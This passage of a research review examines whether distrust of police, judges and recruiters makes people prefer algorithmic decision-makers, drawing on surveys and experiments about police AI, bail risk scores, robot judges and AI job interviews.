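| Detecting officers' misconduct | 3.08 | 2.58 |

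Democrats may like AI more in general, as other research has found, and this may outweigh their doubts about the police. Schiff and colleagues also suggest that Democrats may prefer the risk of a biased algorithm to the risk of a biased officer. This second explanation would be closer to the distrust hypothesis, but participants didn't compare the tools with officers working without them, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

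Groups with low trust in the police can differ in their views of police AI. For *Divergent Perspectives*, Samuels-Wortley, Wortley and Blair (2026) surveyed 2,014 Canadians in May 2025. They cite earlier research in which Black and Indigenous Canadians trusted the police far less than White Canadians did. In their own survey, Black and South Asian respondents were the most supportive of police AI, while Indigenous respondents were the least confident that it would improve safety or that the police would use it ethically.

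Black and South Asian respondents were also the most concerned about AI surveillance and predictive policing. Samuels-Wortley and colleagues conclude that Black and Indigenous Canadians reject ungoverned technology rather than AI itself. This is plausible, since over 70% of all respondents considered government regulation of police AI important. But the survey included only 193 Black, 164 Indigenous and 90 South Asian people, and the comparison didn't adjust for age or location.

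### Support without trust

People can support AI in policing without trusting it. *The “trust paradox” of AI* (Dolan, 2023) describes an American conjoint experiment in which Kreps, George, Lushenko and Rao asked 1,008 people in October 2022 about five uses of AI: police surveillance, armed drones, self-driving cars, surgery and content moderation. People tended to support these uses more than they trusted them, and the gap was widest for police surveillance. Belief in the technology's benefits, confidence in safeguards and fear of missing out helped to explain the gap.

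The distrust in that experiment was of the technology, not the police. Still, the experiment suggests one reason why 30% of people with no trust in the police supported facial recognition in the Home Office survey. They may want the police to catch violent criminals even if they wouldn't trust officers to treat them fairly. Three-quarters of all respondents agreed that the technology makes it easier to catch criminals.

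Surveys since 2025 suggest that the British public as a whole doubts the police but supports their use of AI. Bradford, Weirich and colleagues surveyed 1,484 people for *Public confidence in the police* (2025) and found that few thought the police met minimum standards. Sheffield Hallam University's *National consultation reveals public support for AI in policing* (2025) reports that over 60% of people support police use of AI. But according to Biometric Update's *UK citizens say the police should be using AI*, nearly 40% of respondents to the consultation were unwilling to give their personal data to train police systems. Many also feared that the police would blame the technology when something went wrong.

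Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets* (2026) reports that people in England and Wales supported facial recognition in February 2026 but were clearly uncomfortable with AI chatbots in policing. Growing familiarity with chatbots evidently hasn't made people want to deal with one when they contact the police.

Some opponents of facial recognition want officers to use more of their own judgement. Research for the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, found that fear of police over-reliance on the technology was among the strongest predictors of discomfort, along with concerns about privacy and civil liberties. Someone who worries that officers will accept the software's results without question has at least some faith in the officers' own judgement, whereas the driver who prefers a camera because she distrusts officers is worried about that judgement.

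### Discretion, control or contact?

One explanation for these results is that distrust of the police makes people favour machines that remove officers' discretion and oppose machines that officers control. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for the idea that people like machines with no discretion. Across five studies, people rated AI more positively than humans when its role was to uphold existing moral rules, because they thought the AI had no ulterior motives.

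The rule against running a red light is well settled, so a driver who suspects officers of ulterior motives should like the camera for the same reason. Facial recognition is different because someone must first decide whose faces to look for. The driver could still suspect the motives of whoever chose the faces, even if the software has none. Nyilasy and colleagues studied consumers, though, and people may think differently about a machine that could punish them.

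People outside the police seem to care about the motives behind automated policing. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes research by Haque and colleagues, who brought community members, technical experts and police together to discuss a crime-mapping application. Community members were more likely than the experts to question why anyone wanted the tool. Better accuracy would do little to answer that objection. Unease also has sources other than distrust of the police. The same paper cites interviews with 40 Police Scotland practitioners, who were themselves averse to facial recognition and predictive risk assessment.

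Other results fit the explanation less well. If people who distrust the police want to restrain officers' discretion, they should strongly prefer Schiff and colleagues' misconduct detector to predictive policing. Strong Democrats preferred it by only 0.09 points, and participants as a whole showed no preference. Black participants leaned toward misconduct detection over predictive policing more than other participants did, but the result was barely significant (p = 0.049), and their answers about trust, taxes and personal data showed no such difference. This may be because the police would run the misconduct detector themselves, and people who distrust the police may not expect them to act on its findings.

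Respondents in *Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* largely agreed with using facial recognition to find offenders and missing persons, but not with using it to automate police work. Focus groups in the same research had mentioned automation as an advantage, so people's views may depend on which tasks they have in mind.

Another, simpler explanation is that people who distrust the police want to avoid meeting them. A red-light camera leads to a letter, whereas live facial recognition can end with an officer approaching someone in the street, and predictive policing sends more officers to a neighbourhood. Miller and Keiser's result about searches fits this explanation at least as well as one about discretion.

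The Home Office survey offers a little more support. The most widely accepted use of facial recognition was identifying a suspect from a picture after a crime, which 97% found at least sometimes acceptable. The least accepted, at 84%, was letting an officer photograph someone in the street to check who they are. But "at least sometimes acceptable" is an easy standard to meet, and people may accept the first use more readily because the crime has already happened.

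An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing two uses of the same red-light camera. In one, the camera would trigger a mailed fine. In the other, it would alert a nearby officer, who would have to pull over every driver it caught. Neither use would let an officer choose whom to stop, so if distrustful drivers object mainly to that choice, they should prefer both to an officer on the corner who decides whom to stop. If they object mainly to contact with the police, they should prefer only the mailed fine. If they distrust anything the police run, they should like neither.

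## Would people rather have a judge or an algorithm decide on bail?

A traffic camera can spare a driver an encounter with the police, but a bail algorithm can't, because the defendant has already been arrested. An American judge then decides whether she goes home or waits in jail until her trial. The judge can release her on a promise to return, set conditions, require money as a guarantee (cash bail), or keep her in jail. The judge can err by releasing someone who then commits a crime or by jailing someone who would have done no harm.

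A risk assessment is meant to reduce both. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use, is based on nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record, including past convictions and missed court dates. It gives each fact points and turns the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk that she will miss court and one for the risk of a new arrest. The judge sees the scores and can follow or ignore them.

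Distrust could lead a defendant to prefer either a judge or an algorithm. If she thinks judges are harder on people who look like her, she may favour a formula that doesn't consider her appearance. But the formula uses her criminal record, which the police and courts created. If she thinks officers have spent years arresting her neighbours for things they ignore elsewhere, she may regard the score as just the opinion of the police.

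### Choosing with the error rates in view

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, surveyed 9,030 Americans from May to July 2022 about who should make decisions. About half considered bail, and the rest considered bank loans. In a conjoint experiment, each person saw ten pairs of decision makers and picked one from each pair. Some people always chose between two humans, some between two algorithms, and some between a human and an algorithm.

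Each decision maker came with three figures, which in the bail version varied at random between 10% and 50%. One was the share of defendants who committed a crime after a mistaken release. The other two were false positive rates, the shares of low-risk White and minority defendants wrongly kept in jail. Bansak and Paulson treat low figures on all three as efficiency. They define unfairness as the difference between the two false positive rates, so a judge who wrongly jails 30% of low-risk White defendants and 40% of low-risk minority defendants has an unfairness of 10 percentage points.

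| One percentage point more of ... | Change in the chance of being chosen for bail decisions (points) |
|---|---|
| crime by released defendants | −1.1 |
| minority defendants wrongly jailed | −0.8 |
| White defendants wrongly jailed | −0.6 |
| difference between the two groups | −0.2 |

Unfairness had the smallest effect. Eliminating a 20-point racial difference made a decision maker about 4 points more popular (20 × 0.2), about as much as cutting both false positive rates by 3 points (3 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.6 = 4.2). The effects ranked in the same order for loans, and the order changed little with participants' race or party.

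"Efficiency over fairness" is a slightly misleading summary, though, because wrongful jailing counts as inefficiency in the study. A participant who cared most about innocent Black defendants being jailed would have avoided deciders with a high minority false positive rate, and her choices would have counted as a preference for efficiency. Participants put more weight on errors against minority defendants than on errors against White ones. The difference was especially large among nonwhite participants and Democrats, and it disappeared among Republicans.

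When asked directly, people also stated priorities that differed from their choices. In the bail version, 26% named equal false positive rates as their top priority, and only 20% named low false positive rates. They may like fairness more in principle than in practice, or they may have given the answer they thought they should. The survey showed both false positive rates but not the difference between them, so some people may not have worked it out. But people who took longer over the survey, or who had a college degree, gave unfairness no more weight than others did.

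Participants chose a judge over an algorithm for bail decisions by 7.6 points (about 54% to 46%), and a human over an algorithm for loans by 4.3 points. The performance figures were random, so the judges were no better on average. An algorithm could overcome the preference for judges if the defendants it released committed crimes at a rate 8 points lower than those the judge released. Eliminating even the largest possible racial difference would not be enough on its own.

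People's choices varied with how they rated judges against algorithms, and this matters more for the distrust hypothesis than the average does. Bansak and Paulson asked participants whether judges or algorithms do better in the real world at keeping crime low and at treating racial groups equally. About 33% said algorithms did better at both, and they chose the algorithm 56% of the time. About 40% said judges did better at both, and they chose the judge 63% of the time. So about a third of the public seems to lean towards algorithms because they think judges perform worse.

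The people in that third don't necessarily distrust judges, since they may think well of judges and even better of software. Each of the two questions also offered three answers, "judges" and two kinds of algorithm, and choosing either kind counted as favoring algorithms. Someone who answered at random was therefore four times as likely to be counted as favoring algorithms on both questions (2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9) as judges on both (1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9). The questions also came after ten rounds of choosing, and by then some people may have adjusted their beliefs to match their choices.

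The preference also varied by party, with Republicans favouring the judge by 12.7 points and Democrats by 4.5. Democrats were also more favourable to police AI in the experiment by Schiff and colleagues, so the gap could reflect their general liking for the technology, a lower opinion of judges, or both. The survey's direct questions were about performance and priorities, and none that Bansak and Paulson describe measured trust in the courts.

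### Robot judges and the value of a hearing

In 2019, news reports said that Estonia was building a robot judge to settle small claims, but the government later clarified that it had no such project. Evidence about what people think of robot judges therefore comes mainly from experiments with hypothetical ones.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, ran two vignette experiments on how fair Americans consider the process behind a decision, regardless of its result. The vignettes involved bail, sentencing or a consumer dispute, and varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the person affected got a hearing, and whether the decision was easy to interpret. Participants saw the human judges as fairer. Innovation Origins, a technology news site, reports that about 6,000 adults took part and that human judges averaged only 4.4 on a 7-point scale, with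 AI judges slightly lower.

A hearing raised the ratings of AI judges as well as human ones, so people did not find it pointless to plead with a machine. An AI judge that held a hearing or gave an interpretable decision could seem as fair as a human judge who did neither. That comparison is realistic for bail, since some bail hearings last only a few minutes and the defendant may barely speak.

Chen and colleagues found that doubts about whether the AI was accurate and thorough explained more of the human advantage than doubts about whether it understood the defendant or gave her a voice. The analysis was exploratory, but it is somewhat encouraging for the distrust hypothesis. Someone who has watched a judge rush through thirty cases in one morning has little reason to think judges are thorough, and so might not see a human advantage at all.

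Other experiments have had mixed results. *Algorithms in the court* cites work by Yalcin and colleagues in which people trusted human judges more. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) cites an experiment in which 958 Dutch people rated automated decisions as more useful than those of human experts in important judicial matters. It also cites earlier work by Watamura in which people trusted a robot judge as much as a human one when the robot showed empathy for the defendant.

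Watamura and colleagues ran two experiments in which a judge and an AI disagreed. In Japan, ordinary citizens sit with professional judges and help decide sentences. About 1,700 people in each experiment were asked to imagine doing this in a murder case. In the first experiment, a woman had strangled her husband, either because he beat her or because she was fed up with his chronic illness. Half the participants read that the judge recommended prison and the AI a suspended sentence, and the other half read the reverse. Participants then answered on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

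If people deferred more to the judge, sentences should have been harsher when the judge recommended prison than when the algorithm did. They weren't in either experiment, although the woman's motive made a large difference in the first (3.4 for the abused wife and 5.2 for the other).

Watamura and colleagues infer that jurors may consider an AI's opinion on a par with a judge's. The result would look the same if jurors had ignored both, and nobody decided the case without advice, so it is hard to know whether the advice had any effect. It would also look the same if half the jurors had followed the judge and half the AI, as one would expect if trusting and distrustful people reacted in opposite ways. A question about trust in the courts could have checked this, but the first experiment didn't include one. The researchers also excluded more than half of that experiment's participants (948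 of 1,735) for getting at least one of three simple questions about the story wrong.

### Groups with less trust in the courts

Most researchers on this subject have compared racial groups instead of measuring trust. They reason that Black Americans trust the courts less and so should favour the algorithm more.

The best-known survey is evidence against the idea that distrust makes people prefer algorithms. For *Public Attitudes Toward Computer Algorithms* (Smith, 2018), Pew Research Center asked 4,594 American adults about a risk score that helps decide whether to release prisoners on parole. Parole differs from bail because people up for parole have already been convicted, but the tools are similar. Among Black adults, 61% thought the score would be unfair to the people it assessed, compared with 49% of White adults and 38% of Hispanic adults.

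Black adults were more likely than White adults (45% to 25%) to call it fair for businesses to use a score to decide whom to offer loans and discounts, so a general dislike of algorithms can't explain their objection to the parole score. They seem to have objected to the use of a score in parole decisions specifically, as we would expect if distrust of the justice system spilled over to its algorithms. Hispanic adults don't fit this pattern well. About as many of them (47%) called the finance score fair, but they were the least worried of the three groups about the parole score.

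The reasons people gave offer little support for the distrust hypothesis. Overall, 42% found the parole score acceptable, and about one in ten of those, or roughly 4% of all adults, said it would be fairer or less biased than the current system. One of them, an 81-year-old man, thought that many Black men in prison would probably be eligible for parole under more objective criteria. The 56% who found the score unacceptable mostly objected that every case is different or that people can change. Only 9% of them mentioned bias or profiling.

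But Smith, like the Home Office in its facial recognition survey, didn't ask about the human alternative. When researchers do include a human decision maker, Black and other minority participants often seem to favour the machine more than White participants do. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an American study by Kim and Peng (2024) in which people were generally averse to AI judges, but racial and ethnic minorities approved of them more than the majority group did.

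*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the robot-court experiments with 7,651 participants, found something similar. It mainly studied judges who review an algorithm's recommendation, but it also compared judges with algorithms that decide alone. Black participants also saw the human court as fairer, but by a significantly smaller margin than White participants, according to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, a summary of a seminar on the project. In regression terms, b3 is positive and the gap is still below zero, which is movement toward levelling.

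*Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025) reports on a study of 1,800 Americans, with equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants. Half read a story about a bail decision and half read one about sentencing. The judge relied on expertise alone, on expertise and an AI tool, or entirely on the tool. The table shows how fair participants thought the process was, on a scale from 1 to 5, when the judge used only expertise and when the judge used only the tool.

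| Participants | Bail: expertise alone | Bail: AI alone | Gap | Sentencing: expertise alone | Sentencing: AI alone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.48 | 3.09 | −0.39 | 3.59 | 3.49 | −0.10 |
| Hispanic | 3.36 | 3.21 | −0.15 | 3.44 | 3.09 | −0.35 |
| White | 3.38 | 3.15 | −0.23 | 3.41 | 3.21 | −0.20 |

All six gaps are negative, so no group favoured the AI. Black participants had the widest gap for bail and the narrowest for sentencing. Fine and colleagues suggest that Black participants may see AI in sentencing as a limit on a judge's discretion. But judges also have plenty of discretion over bail, where the pattern reversed. Averaged over the two decisions, the gap was between 0.2 and 0.25 points in every group, so the racial differences in each decision look like noise.

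Black participants saw more fairness in sentencing by AI alone than others did. When the judge combined expertise with the tool, Black participants' ratings were about the same as White participants' or slightly lower. The abstract overstates the result with its claim that Black participants saw more fairness in "AI-augmented decisions" than others did.

Fine's results may differ from those of Chen's larger study because participants read different scenarios. In Chen's, the algorithm replaced the judge, while in Fine's, a judge remained but deferred to the algorithm. Someone who distrusts judges may find that worse than either a judge who uses expertise or an algorithm that decides alone. When Fine's participants picked words to describe what they had read, the balance of positive over negative words was 7.2 for the judge who used expertise and 1.4 for the one who deferred to the tool.

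Fine and colleagues asked about trust in judges, with items such as whether judges are fair and impartial. But they asked after the story, which changed the answers, so the answers can't show how much people distrusted judges beforehand. The answers also cast doubt on using race as a stand-in for distrust. Black participants rated judges' legitimacy slightly higher than White participants did (3.30 against 3.21), although Fine and colleagues had chosen the groups because national surveys show the opposite.

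Another of their results seems to conflict with substitution. People who thought judges trusted AI tools were more likely to trust the tools too, and this link was considerably stronger among Black participants than among White ones. If Black participants wanted AI as a way to avoid judges, believing that judges trusted the tools should have raised their own trust less, or even lowered it. But the result is only a correlation between two answers on the same questionnaire, and people may have assumed that judges think as they do.

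### What kind of algorithm?

People may also disagree about what a fair algorithm would do. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) described an algorithm that helps courts with bail to 595 Americans and one that helps companies with hiring to another 598. The "fair" version was equally likely to recommend people from any demographic group. Given two people with similar records, the "discriminatory" version favoured the one from a historically privileged group, and the "affirmative" version favoured the one from a group that had suffered discrimination. A fourth set of participants was not told whom the algorithm favoured.

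For bail, participants overall liked the fair algorithm best and disliked the affirmative and discriminatory ones about equally. Participants who weren't White thought the affirmative algorithm was fairer and more objective than White participants did, and they trusted and supported it more. They rated it about as highly as the fair one, while White participants rated it about the same as the discriminatory one. In hiring, liberals were more supportive of the affirmative algorithm, and there was no clear difference by race. Lima and colleagues suggest that race is more prominent in Americans' minds when the subject is criminal justice.

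The important comparison for the distrust hypothesis is between minority and White participants. Minority participants were no more favourable to either the ordinary bail algorithm or the fair one. If experience of biased courts made people want a neutral machine, minority participants should have been more favourable to the fair algorithm. The test was weak, because only about 50 minority participants saw each version, and they included Asian and multiracial people as well as Black people. Participants also didn't rate a human judge. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call for more comparisons between AI and human judges because we can learn about both from them. Opinion research would benefit from such comparisons too.

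Lima and colleagues came closer than most to measuring distrust of the courts at the right moment, before describing the algorithm. They asked a third of participants how fair bail decisions are in their country, without any prompting about injustice. They wanted to see whether thinking about fairness changed people's opinions of the algorithms, and found that it didn't. The data are public, so anyone could check whether the roughly 200 people who answered the question about bail liked the algorithm more if they thought the current system was unfair.

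### The campaign against risk scores

Organised groups with strong reasons to distrust the courts have mostly not asked for algorithms. In July 2018, more than 100 American civil rights, digital rights and community organisations signed a joint statement against pretrial risk assessment tools. They argued that the data behind the scores reflect unequal policing and prosecution, so the scores would repeat the inequality and make it look scientific. If courts used the tools anyway, the signatories wanted the tools never to recommend detention and anyone facing detention to get a full hearing with a lawyer.

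This is a fairly pure case of spillover, but the signatories weren't asking for judges to have full discretion either. They wanted courts to stop demanding cash bail and to release most people before trial. Neither option would have matched their view in a survey that offered only "judge" or "algorithm".

California's voters faced a similar difficulty in November 2020. The state had passed a law in August 2018 to replace cash bail with risk assessment, and opponents forced a referendum on it, Proposition 25. About 56% voted against the law, so cash bail stayed in place. Bansak and Paulson note that the result surprised much of the state's political elite, since cash bail had long been unpopular there. The opposition spent roughly $10 million on a campaign that portrayed the algorithms as discriminatory, and its lead argument in the official voter guide was about bias against minorities and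 the poor.

Judges were part of both options, so the 56% and 44% can't be read as support for judges and for machines. The choice was whether most people's release from jail would depend on money or on a score. Under cash bail, a judge can set an amount, and the defendant then goes home if she can pay it. Under the new law, a score would have sorted defendants by risk, and a judge could still have held a high-risk defendant after a hearing.

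The "no" side was also an odd alliance, which included the bail bond industry and some civil rights advocates. The industry, which lends defendants bail money for a fee, paid for much of the campaign because the law would have put it out of business. The advocates distrusted the scores or thought the law gave judges too much power to detain people. Other voters may have worried about crime, or voted no because they didn't understand the question. Someone who distrusted judges, bail bondsmen and algorithms could reasonably have voted either way.

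The campaign emphasized bias, but Americans in the conjoint experiment gave racial fairness little weight. The two are compatible because participants in the experiment had to give up something else to get fairness, while a campaign can denounce a biased algorithm without mentioning how biased the judges are.

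## Do job applicants who fear bias prefer to be judged by a machine?

In 2025, a recruitment firm in the Philippines let more than 13,000 job applicants choose whether a human recruiter or an AI would interview them, and most chose the AI.

Applicants who choose a machine don't necessarily fear bias. Researchers who measured or created that fear mostly studied imaginary jobs, while those who studied real jobs didn't measure it. We have to combine the two kinds of evidence to learn whether fear of bias leads people to choose a machine.

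### What people say about AI in hiring

In a 2023 Pew Research Center poll, most Americans opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions, and about two-thirds said they wouldn't want to apply to an employer that used AI to help make hiring decisions. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite that poll and add a conjoint experiment with 1,919 American job seekers. Each person saw eight pairs of hiring systems and chose one from each pair. All the systems used AI, but in some the AI decided alone, and in others a human made the final decision. The systems also differed in how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected and in which safeguards they offered.

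Job seekers were about 27 percentage points more likely to pick a system if a human made the decision. Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants had about the same effect. An independent audit for bias added only 7 points, less than any other safeguard. If most job seekers saw human recruiters as the main source of bias, a human decision maker should have been less popular. But a minority may have felt the opposite, which an average wouldn't show. Wang and colleagues found little difference by age, gender or earlier experience of AI evaluation, but they don't report a comparison by experience of discrimination.

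In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) compared racial groups in a survey experiment for RAND, an American research organisation. They gave 5,000 Americans a story about a well-qualified job seeker who submitted a résumé, went through a video interview and didn't get the job. In one version an AI assessed the applicant, and in the other human-resources staff did. A second story described an unemployed person who was entitled to benefits but lost them because they were wrongly suspected of fraud.

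People judged the AI more harshly than humans who made the same decision. White respondents penalised it more than Hispanic and non-White respondents did in their ratings of fairness, accuracy and transparency. Fear of biased humans doesn't seem to explain this difference. Respondents as a whole thought the AI made more errors and was less transparent than the humans, but they didn't consistently see it as more or less biased. The difference between racial groups on bias was very small and ran in the opposite direction. Minority respondents may instead have had fewer doubts about the AI's competence.

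### Applicants who have suffered discrimination

Race is a rough proxy for experience of discrimination, so Koch-Bayram, Kaibel and colleagues (2023) asked people about that experience directly in *&lt;/Click to begin your digital interview&gt;*. They ran one experiment with 209 American job seekers and another with 302 people in the UK. Participants believed they were testing a real company's selection process. They were told that either an algorithm or a person would evaluate them, then recorded video answers to three interview questions, such as how they had handled a conflict at work. Afterward, they rated from 1 to 5 how fair the process was and how attractive the company was as an employer.

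On average, the algorithm lowered perceived fairness by 0.31 points in the first experiment and 0.53 in the second. It also made the company less attractive. The table shows how the machine-human gap depended on discrimination at work. "Less" and "more" mean one standard deviation below and above the average.

| Experiment | Rating | Gap with less discrimination | Gap with more discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
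| US | Fairness | −0.65 | +0.01 |
| US | Attractiveness of employer | −0.57 | −0.08 |
| UK | Fairness | −0.78 | −0.24 |
| UK | Attractiveness of employer | −0.46 | −0.05 |

Applicants who had suffered little discrimination clearly favoured human evaluators, and those who had suffered more had no clear preference. Discrimination seems to have made people think less of human evaluators without making them think much better of algorithms. In the American experiment, each extra point on the five-point discrimination scale lowered the fairness rating of the human process by 0.22 and raised that of the algorithmic one by only 0.09 (−0.22 + 0.31).

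Some of the applicants who had experienced the most discrimination may have favoured the algorithm. If the relationship is linear, the fairness gap in the American experiment changes sign at about 3.5 on the discrimination scale, one point above the average. The UK experiment counted how many of five kinds of unfair treatment a person had experienced. Its gap changes sign at 4.6, so only people who had experienced all five would favour the algorithm, and only by 0.07 points. The estimates are also imprecise. The American gap of +0.01 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.4 to +0.4, which is compatible with a moderate preference either way.

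The experiments can't show that discrimination caused the difference, but there was little support for the obvious alternative explanations. In the American experiment, Koch-Bayram and colleagues found no sign that gender, age, education or ethnicity changed the effect of the algorithm, so women who had never suffered discrimination at work apparently reacted much as men did.

In the UK experiment, some participants also read that the company had chosen its evaluator, an algorithm or a manager, to prevent prejudice and make decisions objective. Reading this had no clear effect on how people who had suffered discrimination rated the process or the company. Perhaps they had heard such promises from employers before, or perhaps one sentence was not enough to convince them. Participants who read it were only slightly more likely than others to agree that the company wanted to prevent bias.

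### Women choosing between a man and an algorithm

Ratings don't show what applicants would choose. In *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, Pethig and Kroenung (2022) tested whether women are more willing to choose an algorithm when the alternative is a man. They ran three experiments with a total of 1,107 Americans recruited on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks.

The first experiment involved 76 women and 42 men, all White, non-Hispanic, unemployed and looking for work. They were told they could earn a $0.50 bonus if an evaluator rated their chance of finding a job within six months higher than that of another random participant. The evaluator could be an algorithm or a research assistant, who was a man for some participants and a woman for others. Nobody was actually evaluated, and everyone got the bonus. In the second experiment, 390 people imagined applying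 for their dream job at a company that let applicants choose their evaluator.

| Participants who chose the algorithm | The human was a man | The human was a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployed women, for a bonus | 66% | 39% |
| Unemployed men, for a bonus | 60% | 71% |
| Women, for an imagined job | 46% | 25% |
| Men, for an imagined job | 26% | 36% |

When money was at stake, most women chose the algorithm over a man, which is substitution. For the imagined job, a slight majority still chose the man over the algorithm, and three-quarters chose a woman over it. Women were more likely to choose the algorithm when the human was a man rather than a woman, by 27 points when money was at stake and 21 points for the imagined job. Only the first experiment produced a majority for the algorithm because women there were more favourable to it from the start. Changing who the human is could matter as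 much as replacing the human, as with Gaozhao and Wright's welfare reviewers.

It is less clear that the women's choices reflect a fear specific to women. Men also chose the algorithm more often when the human was of the other sex. The difference among men was smaller and not statistically significant at the usual threshold, but that doesn't show that women reacted more strongly, for the reason Gelman gives. Pethig and Kroenung don't report a test of whether the effect differed between the sexes. Their regression results for the imagined job imply that it was about 11 points larger among women, with a standard error of about 10, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Perhaps both men and women expect a little favouritism from evaluators of their own sex.

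The result for the imagined job also depends on participants recruited after the planned data collection. Before they were added, 44% of women had chosen the algorithm over a man and 31% over a woman, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.136). Many participants had failed a comprehension check, so the sample was smaller than intended. Pethig and Kroenung recruited 200 more people, and the difference became significant (p = 0.004). They disclose this, but adding participants after seeing a nonsignificant result makes a false positive more likely.

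The third experiment tested whether women choose the algorithm because they think it is more objective. The 288 women imagined applying for a position within their company and rated their preference on a scale from 1 (the human-resources manager) to 7 (the algorithm). The average was 3.52 when the manager was a man and 3.02 when the manager was a woman (p = 0.0498). Both averages are below the midpoint of 4, so the women leaned toward the manager in both cases.

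On an 11-point scale, women rated the algorithm as 0.60 points more objective than a male manager and 0.27 points less objective than a female one. This pattern fits a fear of bias, but the difference between the two comparisons was again borderline (p = 0.061). The manager's gender had an estimated effect of 0.28 points on women's preference through perceived objectivity. Pethig and Kroenung describe this result as marginal and report a 94% confidence interval of 0.002 to 0.573 instead of the usual 95% one, which would be slightly wider. They also asked about objectivity only after women had stated their preference, so some women may have given ratings that justified it, like the partisans studied by Cornil and colleagues.

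A simpler explanation for all three experiments is that women may choose the algorithm because they expect it to be generous rather than fair. The participants either stood to gain from a favourable evaluation or read that they should choose whichever evaluator gave them the best chance, so either expectation could lead a woman to choose the algorithm.

### When the job is real

The experiment in the Philippines gave some applicants a similar choice with a real job at stake. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff for large American and European companies. From March to June 2025, they randomly assigned 67,056 applications to an interview with a human recruiter, a telephone interview with an AI, or a choice between the two. The AI used a large language model to ask follow-up questions. At the start of AI interviews,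 applicants learned that they were talking to an AI and that a human recruiter would review the interview and decide whether to hire them.

Of the 13,079 applicants who made a choice, 78% (10,255) chose the AI. The way the firm offered the choice may have raised that share. If applicants didn't choose in time, the AI phoned them, explained how it worked and asked them to decide, so some people had to request a human while already talking to the machine. Recruiters asked those who applied in person, and 69% of them chose the AI, compared with 82% of those who applied remotely. Some may have found it awkward to tell a recruiter they would prefer a machine, though busy recruiters may also have encouraged them to choose the AI.

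This is a far larger share than in most experiments with imaginary jobs.

| Study | What the machine would do | What was at stake | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claudy and colleagues, first experiment | Decide whether to hire | Imagined job | 23% |
| Pethig and Kroenung, second experiment | Evaluate an application | Imagined job | 33% |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Conduct an interview for a human to judge | Real job | 78% |

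The machines in these studies had different jobs, so the table doesn't show that people say they dislike machines and then choose them when it matters. In the first two studies, the machine judged the applicant, but in the Philippines it only asked the questions and a person did the judging. Wang and colleagues found that job seekers care a great deal about who makes the final decision, so many of the 78% might have chosen a human if the AI had made that decision.

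The applicants were different too. Most were in their twenties and were applying for jobs that paid roughly $280 to $435 a month. Of those who answered a survey, 47% expected AI to affect them positively at work and 19% negatively. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, notes that the experiment covered one provider, one labour market and one type of job. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid position as chief AI economist at the recruitment firm, although he and Henkel state that the firm had no role in the analysis.

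Even so, attitudes to AI predicted the choice only weakly. Of the applicants who expected AI to harm them at work, 65% still chose the AI interviewer, compared with 77% of those who expected it to help them. Wang's job seekers were also somewhat more willing to go through AI hiring than to consider it legitimate. On five-point scales, they rated its legitimacy at 2.85 on average and their intention to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. People who need a job may put up with a process they dislike.

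### Why did applicants choose the AI?

Jabarian and Henkel suggest convenience as a main reason. Applicants could talk to the AI at any time, even right after receiving the invitation, while a recruiter had to find a free slot. This could explain why the AI was more popular among remote applicants. People who came in person had already made the trip, so the time of the interview should have mattered less to them, though they might still have had to wait for a recruiter. The two groups may also have differed in other ways, since applicants chose how to apply. But convenience probably can't account for all of the 69%.

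Some applicants may have expected to be less nervous with a machine, but applicants randomly assigned to the AI found the interview only very slightly less stressful and more comfortable than those assigned to a human, and both differences could easily be due to chance. They also found it less natural. These are averages, however, and the people who dread human interviewers most could have felt real relief. Applicants also had to choose before the interview, so only their expectations could influence the choice.

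Expected advantage is a somewhat better supported explanation. Applicants who chose the AI scored lower on the firm's tests than those who chose a recruiter (3.14 against 3.37 out of 6 in language, and 47.5 against 49.8 out of 100 in analytical skills). According to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*, which summarises a later paper by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi based on the same experiment, applicants choose the interviewer they expect will make them look stronger. An applicant with weak English might hope that a machine would be more patient than a recruiter, or that she could hide the weakness from it more easily. But the score differences are small, so many strong applicants must have chosen the AI too.

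Being assigned to the AI rather than a human raised applicants' chance of a job offer by 12%, from 8.70% to 9.73%. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in a revision of *Voice AI in Firms*, report the same increase and find that the people hired were no less productive. But applicants probably didn't foresee the increase in offers, since only 15% of the firm's own recruiters predicted more offers after AI interviews, while 36% predicted fewer.

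Finally, applicants may have distrusted recruiters. In the survey, 5.98% of those assigned to a human reported that the recruiter had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 3.30% of those assigned to the AI (p = 0.02). The 2025 version gives the counts as 22 out of 346 for the human and 62 out of 1,818 for the AI, which would make the rates 6.4% and 3.4%. The published percentages would be correct if 346 and 1,818 are the numbers who did *not* report discrimination. Either way, the rate with the AI was about half the rate with a human.

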